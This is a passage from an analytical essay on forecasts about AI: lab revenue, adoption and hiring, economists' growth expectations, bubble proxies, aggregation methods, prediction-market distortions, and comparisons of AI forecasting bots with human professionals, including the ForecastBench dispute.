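| Revenue at the start | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | 1.36 |
| Growth during 2025 | × 3.40 | × 4.75 | 1.40 |
| Revenue at the end | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.90 |

The two errors multiply to give the whole miss, since 1.36 × 1.40 = 1.90. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

ln 1.36 + ln 1.40 = 0.31 + 0.33 = 0.64.

The outdated starting figure therefore accounts for about 48% of the miss and the underestimated growth for about 52%. In dollars, the split depends on which error is corrected first. Correcting the starting figure closes 40% of the $14.4 billion gap if it is done first and 56% if it is done after correcting the growth estimate.

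This split assumes that the median respondent multiplied $4.7 billion by 3.4, but the written explanations suggest that many people instead expected revenue to double or triple in a year. As Epoch AI points out, tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, which is only a little closer to the outcome than $16 billion. By that reckoning, the outdated figure explains 28% of the miss. Respondents who noticed the August date could also have allowed for sixteen months of growth instead of twelve, in which case the old figure did not add to their error. The outdated figure therefore explains at most about half of the miss.

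Some respondents may have misread the question and forecast the total revenue for 2025 instead of annualized revenue at the end of the year. If revenue grows at a steady rate from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, the total for the year is

(30.4 − 6.4) ÷ ln 4.75 = $15.4 billion.

A forecaster who foresaw the growth perfectly but misread the question would thus have given almost exactly the median answer.

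Respondents' explanations suggest that this is mostly a coincidence. Nine of the 33 explanations clearly referred to annualized revenue, two referred to the full year, and 22 were too vague to tell. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, pointed out that the figures on the survey page were annualized, so anyone who multiplied them would have got an annualized answer even without understanding the term. The growth rates don't fit the misreading either. Someone who expected revenue to triple from $6.4 billion and forecast the full-year total would have answered about $11.7 billion.

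Metaculus ran the same question as *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024). In February 2025 its seven forecasters had a median of $15.7 billion, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from $8.7 billion to $29.8 billion. By August it had 13 forecasters and showed $29.9 billion, within 2% of the outcome. The February figure only weakly confirms the survey's median, because the people behind the survey also contributed the question and probably some of the forecasters. The August forecast was much easier to make because the companies' growth in the first half of the year was known by then.

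### Revenue in 2026

Forecasters underestimated revenue again the following year. Todd reports that LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. You and Bye estimate that the total rose from about $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August, with Anthropic at $65 billion and OpenAI at a little over $40 billion.

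The superforecasters' figure of $90 billion meant that revenue would triple from its level at the start of the year. That matched the pace of 2024 but was well below that of 2025, so they were expecting a slowdown. Past experience supported them, as You and Bye note that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year. The argument for the trend continuing was that it had held so far. Epoch AI found that steady exponential growth fitted each company's past revenue almost perfectly, though there was weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed since July 2025.

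The companies expected a slowdown as well. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026, and Anthropic expected four times or less. Fourfold growth would have taken Anthropic from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $36 billion, but it had reached nearly twice that by the end of July. If OpenAI's budget refers to annualized revenue, it comes to about $46 billion, which was much closer to what happened. The Information had earlier reported a joint projection of $85 billion in revenue for 2027, which it described as optimistic. In the summer of 2026, the companies were already earning at a higher rate than that.

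Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd made the highest of these forecasts, $225 billion for the end of the year. He thinks this may be his one forecast that turns out too high.

The two companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 depends on how quickly growth is slowing. It nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, though the dates are uncertain. Starting from $105 billion at the end of July, another five months at the recent pace would bring it to about $250 billion. The 2025 pace would bring it to $200 billion, and doubling once a year would bring it to $140 billion. Most forecasters would have been too low in all three cases.

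Forecasters disagree about what the growth of 2026 means for later years. Some think AI coding agents became good enough around the end of 2025 for companies to buy them in large numbers, and that the surge will pass once most of the likely customers have them. Growth slowed in a similar way after ChatGPT's launch, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in the first year and threefold in the second. Others expect each new ability, such as managing a large project or doing office work outside programming, to bring its own surge. Past revenue can't settle this, because a series of surges looks much like a steady trend until the surges stop.

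A slowdown would still leave room for very large revenues. You and Bye describe how growth might fade as the companies mature, from three times a year to two times, then 50%, then 20–30%. Taking 25% for the last step and starting in August 2026, annualized revenue four years later would be

$105 billion × 3 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.25 ≈ $1.18 trillion.

Metaculus forecasters give a 70% chance that the top two labs will pass $1 trillion in revenue in 2030. This is less extravagant than it sounds, because the labs would pass that mark even if their growth slowed fairly gently. The chance of a steeper slowdown could easily account for the other 30%.

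### AI at work and junior hiring

LEAP's panelists also underestimated adoption, though by less. Most expected AI to assist with about 4% of work hours by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual share as 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues put the share at 4.1% in late 2024, so the panelists were predicting essentially no growth. The share of work hours is a different measure from the much larger percentages found in surveys of workers and businesses.

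The odds of an hour being AI-assisted grew by a factor of 1.41 over that year. If they keep growing at that rate, the share of AI-assisted hours will be about 11% at the end of 2027 and 25% at the end of 2030. The median expert expected 8% and 18%, which would now require adoption to grow more slowly, while Todd's own forecast of 12% for 2027 would require it to grow slightly faster. The trend is based on only two survey estimates, so it deserves little confidence.

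In LEAP's fourth survey, at the end of 2025, panelists forecast what share of new hires at 15 large technology companies would have no more than a year of experience. That share had been 15% in 2019 and 2023 and had since fallen to 7%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected it to stay near 7% and reach 7.8% by the end of 2040. Superforecasters expected 10%.

Some panelists thought companies would use AI and contractors in place of beginners, while others cited the wider economy. The forecast doesn't show which explanation a panelist believed or how many young people will find work. If a company cuts its total hiring from 1,000 people to 500 and its junior hiring from 70 to 35, juniors still make up 7% of hires.

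Economists disagree about the cause of the decline in junior jobs. Karger and colleagues cite a US study in which employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other jobs. A study of Danish workers found a similar decline, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. A panelist who correctly forecasts fewer junior hires could therefore still be wrong about AI's role in the decline.

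Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 6% chance that employment in US finance and professional services would fall by more than 1% in a single month before 2030. Because only a sudden drop would count, the forecast doesn't show whether they expected a steady decline. If employment fell by 0.9% every month, a tenth of the jobs would disappear within a year and more than a third within four years, but the question would still resolve No.

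Karger and colleagues also cite some evidence of a gradual change. Since late 2022, employment in the sectors most exposed to AI has lagged behind the rest of the economy, although wages there haven't fallen.

### What economists expect

The study by Karger and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the National Bureau of Economic Research both published the paper, and the Forecasting Research Institute published a summary under the same title, so news stories that cite different versions are describing the same forecasts.

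Respondents first forecast growth, employment and inequality based on everything they believed. They then repeated the forecasts for three scenarios of slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030, and gave a probability for each scenario. LEAP's first survey had asked for a share of colleagues' votes instead of a probability, so this survey's answers are easier to understand.

Economists gave a 47% chance to the moderate scenario, in which AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes a skilled person five days. They gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The other groups gave similar probabilities. Even so, the median economist expected US output to grow by only 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in most official and private forecasts for the next few years.

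| US economy, median economist | All things considered | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in output up to 2050 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Share of adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 58% | 55% |

The share of adults in the labor force was 62.6% in 2025, and the Congressional Budget Office expects about 62.2% in 2050. The economists' forecast for the labor force therefore departs much further from official projections than their forecast for growth. In the rapid scenario, they attributed about half the decline, equivalent to ten million jobs, to AI.

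The rapid scenario has little effect on the overall growth forecast. If there is a 14% chance of 3.5% growth and the overall average is 2.5%, growth in the other scenarios must average about 2.3%. An economist who doubled the chance of rapid progress to 28% would raise her overall forecast by less than 0.2 percentage points. This calculation is approximate because the published figures are medians, but it shows why the forecast depends so much on the 3.5% growth expected in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues likewise found that experts disagreed about long-run growth and jobs mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different views of how soon it would arrive.

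Economists gave several reasons for expecting so little growth from such capable machines. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity. Some parts of the economy will still need human labor, and the slowest of them will hold back the rest. Companies have to build power stations and data centers, which takes years, while an aging population and trade wars pull growth down. These are stronger reasons to expect a delay than to expect a permanently small effect, and a forecast for 2050 allows 24 years for the delay to end. The economists were correspondingly uncertain about the rapid scenario, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050.

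LEAP's experts, who include many computer scientists, expected more. In the panel's tenth survey, the median expert forecast 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that they gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10% growth. The figures cover different sets of countries, but the gap is probably too wide for that to explain much of it.

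So far the economists' caution looks justified. Todd thinks nearly everyone underestimated AI itself, but he agrees that it had not had large effects on output or employment by October 2026, which is what he and most other forecasters had expected.

Short-run growth figures are a poor test of these forecasts. Spending on data centers counts as output when companies build them, whether or not the AI ever makes anyone more productive, so construction alone could bring growth to the economists' 2.5% for a few years. Growth could also reach 2.5% for reasons unrelated to AI, since a difference of half a percentage point is well within normal year-to-year variation.

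Surveys of firms provide a more direct test. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 80% of firms reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, the firms expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7%, raise output by 0.8% and raise productivity by 1.4%. These expectations are roughly consistent, since producing 0.8% more with 0.7% fewer workers means about 1.5% more output per worker. Employees instead expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%, but managers have the advantage of making the hiring decisions.

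Output also omits benefits that people don't pay for. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked panelists how much the average US chatbot user would have to be paid to give up AI for a month. Experts and superforecasters both expected about $450 in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. Both figures are means, which a minority of heavy users who would demand enormous sums can raise substantially. If AI spreads to people who care less about it, the average could fall while the total benefit rises.

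Some questions about society can't be answered with an official figure. For one of these, LEAP used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a level 7 technology, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average level that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. These averages show that the same people became more impressed by AI, but they are difficult to use for anything else because nobody can measure the distance between a credit card and electricity.

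### Public concern

Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated the percentage of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The percentage was about 0.4% in late 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the result was 0.625%.

Concern rose, but by less than the roughly fivefold increase respondents expected. A few forecast more than 5% because they thought job losses and fears about AI safety would suddenly capture the public's attention. Epoch AI's analyst suspects that most people gave the question little thought and chose a small round number. Still, 73% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the answer, a much better result than on revenue, which suggests the error was mild.

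Most polls about AI measure people's opinion of it once someone has raised the subject. In LEAP's eighth survey, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute found that two-thirds of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. The item in the AI Digest survey instead measures how many people name technology ahead of every other national problem. Someone can be very worried about AI and still name the cost of living, so two-thirds and 0.6% can both be accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the mistake as an overestimate of "public salience" (how prominent the issue is), not of public disapproval.

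The item can also miss concern about AI. A person who fears that AI will take her job may answer "unemployment", and someone worried about false videos may answer "elections". Conversely, a person angry about social media may count toward the technology category without having any view on AI.

The numbers are also so small that chance matters. In a poll of 1,000 people, 0.6% is six people, and the usual margin of error would be about half a percentage point either way. Averaging several months of polls reduces the noise, but the result depends on which months the organizers include. The level for 2024 was 0.38% if they averaged from September and 0.45% if from March, and that difference is a large part of the rise forecasters were trying to predict.

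### Asking about a bubble

A bubble is a rise in prices that later earnings do not justify. Because those earnings are unknown when a question closes, question writers use proxies such as investment and share prices, and usually leave out the word "bubble".

Investment is the most common proxy for an AI bubble. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* includes a market on whether capital spending by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta will rise by at least 30% over 2025. Traders at one point in 2026 gave that an 87% chance. A high chance of rising investment is poor evidence against a bubble, because investment tends to be heaviest shortly before one bursts, and companies may keep paying for buildings they ordered before the crash. Metaculus showed a 95% chance that global corporate spending on AI would be at least $700 billion during 2029, but spending could collapse in 2027 and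 recover in time for that question to resolve Yes.

On the same Manifold page, traders gave Google an 84% chance of outperforming the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Google could outperform the index even while losing value, for example if its shares fell by 25% and the index fell by 30%. A general crash in AI shares would pull down the index too, since some of its largest members are AI companies.

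LEAP's closest equivalent was a question about the market value of leading AI companies per employee, which was $14.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. The median expert expected $20 million by the end of 2030. For 2026, the median expert saw a one-in-four chance of $13 million or less, a fall of at least 8%. Some panelists wrote that current valuations were a bubble, and others that AI agents would let companies earn much more without hiring. The ratio isn't a reliable way to determine which group is right, because value per employee rises by about 7% if a company loses 20% of its value and lays off 25% of its staff.

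A better question would specify a fall in price, but its writer would still have to decide where to measure the fall from. Suppose a share rises by 60% and then loses 40% of its value. It ends at

1.60 × 0.60 = 0.96

of its starting price. If the criteria measure from the highest price, this is a crash. If they measure from the day the question opened, the share has barely moved. The writer must also choose between a single day's closing price, which a brief panic could push below the threshold, and an average over several weeks.

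Even a well-defined fall in share prices wouldn't show that the earlier price was a bubble, because higher interest rates can pull down the shares of a healthy company. Pairing the question with one about revenue would help. If AI shares halve while revenue keeps doubling, investors had probably paid too much for a business that works. If revenue falls too, customers have also decided that AI is worth less to them than they thought.

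## Combining forecasts, updating them, and adding AI forecasters

After a crowd makes its forecasts, the organizers want to combine them into one number to publish. The method they choose can change that number considerably. Suppose five people give 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 80% as the chance that a company will release a new model this month.

| Method | Combined forecast | If the last person says 99.9% instead of 80% |
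|---|---|---|
| Mean | 29% | 33% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Average in log-odds | 23% | 48% |

For the third method, the organizers average the five log-odds and turn the result back into a probability. They get the same answer by multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root:

(0.053 × 0.11 × 0.25 × 0.43 × 4)^(1/5) ≈ 0.30,

and odds of 0.30 are a probability of 23%.

The mean is the right choice when the forecasts rest on different assumptions, only one of which can be true. If a new training method is as likely to work as to fail, and the chance of a record score is 80% if it works and 10% if it fails, the overall chance is 45%, the mean of the two. Averaging the log-odds would wrongly give 40%.

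Averaging log-odds suits forecasters who have each weighed everything they know. A move from 1% to 0.1% cuts the odds tenfold, so it changes the log-odds average a lot and the mean hardly at all. This helps if the extreme forecaster knows something but does harm if she is careless, as the last column shows. The median protects against careless or mischievous forecasts, but it gives a well-informed forecaster at 80% no more influence than one at 21%.

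On 856 resolved Metaculus questions from several years ago, the log-odds average had a Brier score of 0.116, the median 0.121 and the mean 0.122. On a more recent subset of 330, the log-odds average and the median were almost equal, at 0.090 and 0.091. The choice of method matters less on most questions than it does for the five forecasts above, because most crowds are less divided.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) compared many methods on forecasts from geopolitical tournaments. They distinguish between the effects of combining on bias, noise and information. Averaging cancels noise, the random scatter in people's judgments, but it doesn't cancel a shared bias and can waste information. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and each finds a different piece of evidence that justifies 70%. All three methods in the table give 70%. Someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the odds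 (2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44) and say 84%.

Some organizers push the combined forecast further from 50%, which is called extremizing. This makes the forecast overconfident if the forecasters all relied on the same article, because they then had only one piece of evidence between them. People who forecast AI often read the same articles, so extremizing is risky on AI questions.

### Why newer forecasts count for more

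A forecast of which model will lead at the end of the month may become worthless after a major release. Hassoun, MacKay and Powell (2025), in *Kairosis*, describe two common remedies: steadily reducing a forecast's weight as it ages, or using only the latest 20% of forecasts. Their method estimates when the forecasts shifted, presumably because of news, and gives most of the weight to those made since. On a 2017 question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, it detected a shift in early August and gave later forecasts weights of at least 0.8 and earlier ones less than 0.25. The method did better than the standard ones in a test on 650 Metaculus questions.

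The community prediction on a yes-or-no question is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus says this method makes it respond to big changes of opinion without being very sensitive to outliers. In the formula the site has used, the *n*th forecast, counting from the oldest current one, has a weight proportional to e^√*n*. With 100 forecasters, the latest 20 have about 70% of the weight. Suppose 50 people have forecast 20%, a new model comes out, and ten of them change their forecasts to 60%. An ordinary median would stay at 20%, but the community prediction jumps to 60% because the ten newest forecasts have about 58% of the weight.

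This makes the forecast quick to change, but it also gives whoever visited last a lot of influence, and the people who rush to the site after a launch may be those most impressed by it. The forecast can also move when nobody has changed their mind. In an example from Metaculus' help page, forecasters at 80%, 60% and 20% produce a community prediction of 60%. If the one at 60% withdraws, the prediction drops to 50%. Many AI questions have so few forecasters that one departure can have this effect.

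When a question has several possible answers, the median forecasts may not add up to 100%, so Metaculus rescales them. Suppose three people divide 100% among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as 70–20–10, 20–70–10 and 10–20–70. The medians are 20%, 20% and 10%, which Metaculus scales up to 40%, 40% and 20%. The means would have been 33%, 37% and 30%. OpenAI's probability is a third lower with the rescaled medians than with the means, because two of the three people gave it only 10%.

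For questions with numeric answers, the site averages the forecasters' entire probability curves. The published range therefore includes both disagreement among forecasters and each person's own uncertainty. The bands in charts of LEAP's results usually show only the disagreement.

Until November 2024, Metaculus also published a forecast that weighted users by their track record and corrected their habitual errors. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the ordinary community prediction.

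### What a market price combines

A median gives every forecaster equal weight, however confident they are. A critic quoted in *Metaculus and medians* objects that "you can't size your bets", so an expert has no more say than someone guessing, whereas in a market the expert can bet more.

In a simple model, each trader bets the share of her money that maximizes its long-run growth. The price then settles at the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If the five forecasters above are equally rich, the price is 29 cents. If the one at 80% has four times as much money as each of the others, the price is 48 cents. Her extra weight improves the price if she became rich by forecasting well, but she may be rich for another reason, such as an inheritance.

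Many AI markets have few traders, so a wrong price can last. In the Polymarket contract on Anthropic's valuation, a trader who put the chance at 64% or 67% had no reason to trade, because her estimate fell between the buying and selling prices. Her opinion therefore had no effect on the price. Even a large error may not be worth correcting. If a contract costs 50 cents, the true chance is 60%, and a trader can buy only 400 contracts before the price moves, her expected profit is $40, which is little for an afternoon spent reading about AI benchmarks.

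Time causes a different distortion. A trader who buys a contract that settles in four years can't use the money in the meantime. At 4% interest, a 50% chance of a dollar in four years is worth

0.50 ÷ 1.04⁴ ≈ $0.43

today. The opposite bet is worth 43 cents to her too. Since the two sides together cost a dollar, she will buy neither while the price of Yes is anywhere between 43 and 57 cents.

The effect is worse for unlikely events. If the true chance of an event within four years is 2%, a bet against it that pays $1 at the end has a 98% chance of paying off but is worth only 84 cents today. Nobody gains by buying it for more than that, so the price of Yes can stay at 16 cents, eight times the true chance. A 16% market chance of some AI catastrophe within four years may therefore mostly reflect the interest rate. Exchanges can reduce this effect by paying interest on open bets. Monthly "best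 model" markets are hardly affected, since a month's interest on a 50-cent contract is less than a fifth of a cent.

Long bets on general AI have another problem, which interest payments don't solve. A trader who thinks the technology would make everyone rich expects to have less use for her winnings if it arrives, so she will pay less for Yes than her probability implies.

AI markets are also unusually exposed to inside knowledge. Hundreds of people at an AI company may know a model's release date or its test scores before the public does. When they trade, the price becomes more accurate for a while, but everyone who trades against them loses. Suppose a dealer thinks an event has a 50% chance, and one order in five comes from an insider who knows the answer. The other orders are equally likely to be purchases or sales. If the event is going to happen, the chance that the next order is a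 purchase is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.60,

and otherwise it is 0.40. A purchase should therefore raise the dealer's estimate to 60%, and a sale should lower it to 40%. To avoid losing money, she has to sell at 60 cents and buy at 40. A few insiders can thus create the wide gap between prices that keeps honest traders away.

Robinhood tries to keep insiders out by banning trades based on unpublished information about Arena's ranking, but an exchange can't easily tell a well-informed bet from a lucky one. Someone who helps decide when a model comes out could also bet on a date and then argue for it at work. A price that jumps without public news is hard to interpret, because the cause could be an employee who knows the launch date or a single rich trader with a hunch.

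### How far LEAP's panel moved in nine months

Most surveys ask each person only once, so they can't be used to tell whether respondents learn. But LEAP has repeatedly asked where AI will fall on Nate Silver's scale by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute found that over nine months the average answer rose by 0.20 points among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters, which halved the gap between the two groups. The public's average changed by 0.07.

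Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. One point is the distance between credit cards and electricity on this scale, so a forecaster could change their answer substantially and still stay within it.

It is possible to estimate how far a sensible panelist should have moved. She can't know in advance which way news will push her, but the squares of all her future changes should add up, on average, to the variance of her present forecast. In the spring of 2026, the average expert put 35% on level 8, 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10. If nearly all the rest was on levels 6 and 7, the standard deviation was about 1.1 points. With 15 years to go in 2025, and news arriving at a steady rate, the typical change over nine months would be

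1.1 × √(0.75 ÷ 15) ≈ 0.25 points.

The experts' average forecast moved slightly less than this and the superforecasters' moved more, so the panel updated by about the right amount for an ordinary nine months.

Those months were probably unusual. Coding agents improved sharply, and both programming scores and AI companies' revenue far exceeded forecasts, so almost every surprise was in the same direction. But the question was about AI's effect on society, and neither output nor employment had changed much. The proof of the Navier–Stokes problem came four months too late to count. The experts' 0.20 therefore looks somewhat small, but it isn't unreasonable.

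A third round would help to settle this. If forecasters use news properly, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next change. A panel whose forecasts rise by a similar amount every time is reacting to news too slowly. The median date on Metaculus' stricter general-AI question moved more than three years later and then back again, which looks more like overreaction.

Individual panelists, by contrast, seem to have moved too much. If 26% of them changed by more than a point, the standard deviation of the changes was about 0.9, more than three times what the news would normally justify. They probably forgot their first answers and judged the scale afresh. Averaged over at least 200 experts, such noise would shift the group's mean by only about 0.06 points, so the rise of 0.20 is unlikely to be chance.

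### Bots against professionals

AI systems now forecast on the same platforms as people. The simplest bots give a language model the question and some recent news and prompt it for a probability. GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus' bot tournament in spring 2026, is more elaborate. Its maker says it runs several searches at once, reads screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question, and combines the results of several runs. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus' research, reports that 86% of the prize-winning bot makers surveyed in late 2025 combined several forecasts.

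A year before that tournament, bots were well behind the best human forecasters. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested leading models on 464 Metaculus questions. The models appeared to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts.

Metaculus runs the most direct comparison of bots and human forecasters in its FutureEval tournaments. It pays ten professional forecasters with strong records, its "Pros", to answer some of the bots' questions, and hides their answers from the bots. It then combines the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another, mostly by taking medians. The bot team's head-to-head score is negative if it did worse than the Pros and zero if the teams did equally well. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the earlier scores, and Wilson (2026) gives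 the latest in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

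The last interval is estimated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. A p-value that high means two equally good teams would usually finish further apart than these did. The interval is still consistent with a real lead of several points for either team, so the summer result doesn't prove they are equally good. The improvement since the second quarter of 2025 is much too large to be luck.

The bots look worse when forecasters are compared individually. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring 2026, and four did in summer. In spring, the bots did relatively well on numeric questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though the samples were small. The Pros won 64% of the questions that season, but the bots' wins were often by larger margins.

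FutureEval also shows that a bigger crowd isn't always better. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. In summer, the ten best bots together scored −0.26, while all 274 together scored −12.08. Adding weak forecasters to strong ones helps only if their errors are different enough to cancel, but many of these bots run on the same few models.

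The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to both people and bots. In summer 2025, a simple bot run by Metaculus came 37th out of 551. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that bots held first place and four other places in the top ten of the summer Cup. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reports that AI systems finished first and second in September, the first time any had won.

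De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches, because the Cup isn't a controlled comparison. Anyone can enter, so luck partly decides who wins. It also isn't strictly people against machines, since the top human forecasters already use AI for research. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks he overestimated human judgment. A model can do in half an hour what would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

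### The dispute over ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

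Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, had already objected to such comparisons. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) made three main complaints. The human forecasts all date from 2024, so people and AI systems have answered different questions. Many questions concern weather, sports or finance, where quick access to data matters more than judgment. With new AI systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by luck.

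After the July announcement, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally forecast. It also pointed out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, and a model that copies good prices will look like a good forecaster.

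*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, examined the copying problem on 423,396 market forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been given, and none did clearly better after Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On the benchmark's scale, where always forecasting 50% scores 50, the institute's own simple bots scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Most of these bots' apparent skill on market questions therefore came from the human traders who set the price. The superforecasters saw the prices too, so comparing them with Cassi's system is fairer than the complaint suggests.

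The objection about old human forecasts is a good one, and the institute, which also makes it, planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. But the objection doesn't apply to FutureEval, where Pros and bots answer the same questions in the same months. Good Judgment cited Metaculus as reporting that its Pros led the bots in every tournament "by a large margin". That was true until the second quarter of 2025 but false in 2026. The complaint about updating applies to both, since Metaculus (2026) told bot makers that FutureEval's usual tournaments don't require bots to revise their forecasts.

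On questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems probably match strong human forecasters who answer only once. We don't yet know whether they match a team of superforecasters who argue and update their forecasts for a year.

In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030. A linear extrapolation of past results had given an earlier date, November 2026.

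### Bots on questions about AI

All these contests cover general questions. The 297 questions in FutureEval's spring tournament covered 17 subjects, including AI. One was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. The Pros answered only 99 of the 297, or about six per subject, which is far too few to score the bots on AI alone.

The limited evidence on AI questions is discouraging. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem during the year, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. One such miss is weak evidence, since events with a 5% chance do happen. Some of the experts Alexander cites doubt that the underestimates need a special explanation.

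Bots are likely to be slow to recognize progress in generative AI. A language model learns from text that ends on a certain date, so its knowledge of other models is out of date unless it searches for news. Its instructions can also make it cautious. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sound for questions about ceasefires, but it leads to forecasts that are too low for test scores that double within months.

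Bots have also had trouble with conditional questions, which are common in AI policy. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this around late 2025 and found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

Some bots also trade on prediction markets. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) repeats one founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes the account, but founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it. Even if the account is true, it doesn't show how well the bot forecasts AI, because Kalshi lists markets on many other subjects.

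### When the crowd asks the same model

Metaculus excludes bots from the community prediction by default, but it cannot exclude a bot's forecast that a member enters as their own.

For the member herself, consulting AI is usually a good idea. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a model that is now very old, improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. But a crowd can get worse while all its members get better. If *N* forecasters each have a typical error of *s*, and the correlation between any two errors is *r*, the typical error of their average is

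*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *N*).

The second term shrinks as the crowd grows, and the first doesn't. The table gives two invented crowds of 100 people.

| | Typical error of one member | Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 points | 0.1 | 6.6 points |
| With the same AI | 16 points | 0.5 | 11.4 points |

Each member's error has fallen by a fifth, but the crowd's has risen by more than 70%. In this example, the crowd is worse off once the correlation exceeds about 0.16. Nobody has measured the correlation on real AI questions well enough to tell whether today's crowds are above or below that level.

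The danger is greatest when the shared source is biased, which seems likely in forecasts about AI. If popular models are all behind the news about AI, a hundred people who consult them will all make forecasts that are too low. Those forecasts will also be closer together, so a reader who mistakes agreement for accuracy will trust them more.

Forecasters can also copy each other in a circle. A bot might rely on the market price, a Metaculus member might rely on the bot's forecast, and a trader might then take the community prediction as confirmation of the price. The three sources agree, but together they provide only as much evidence as one. Dominus found 77 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench that had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, though he points out that this alone doesn't prove copying.

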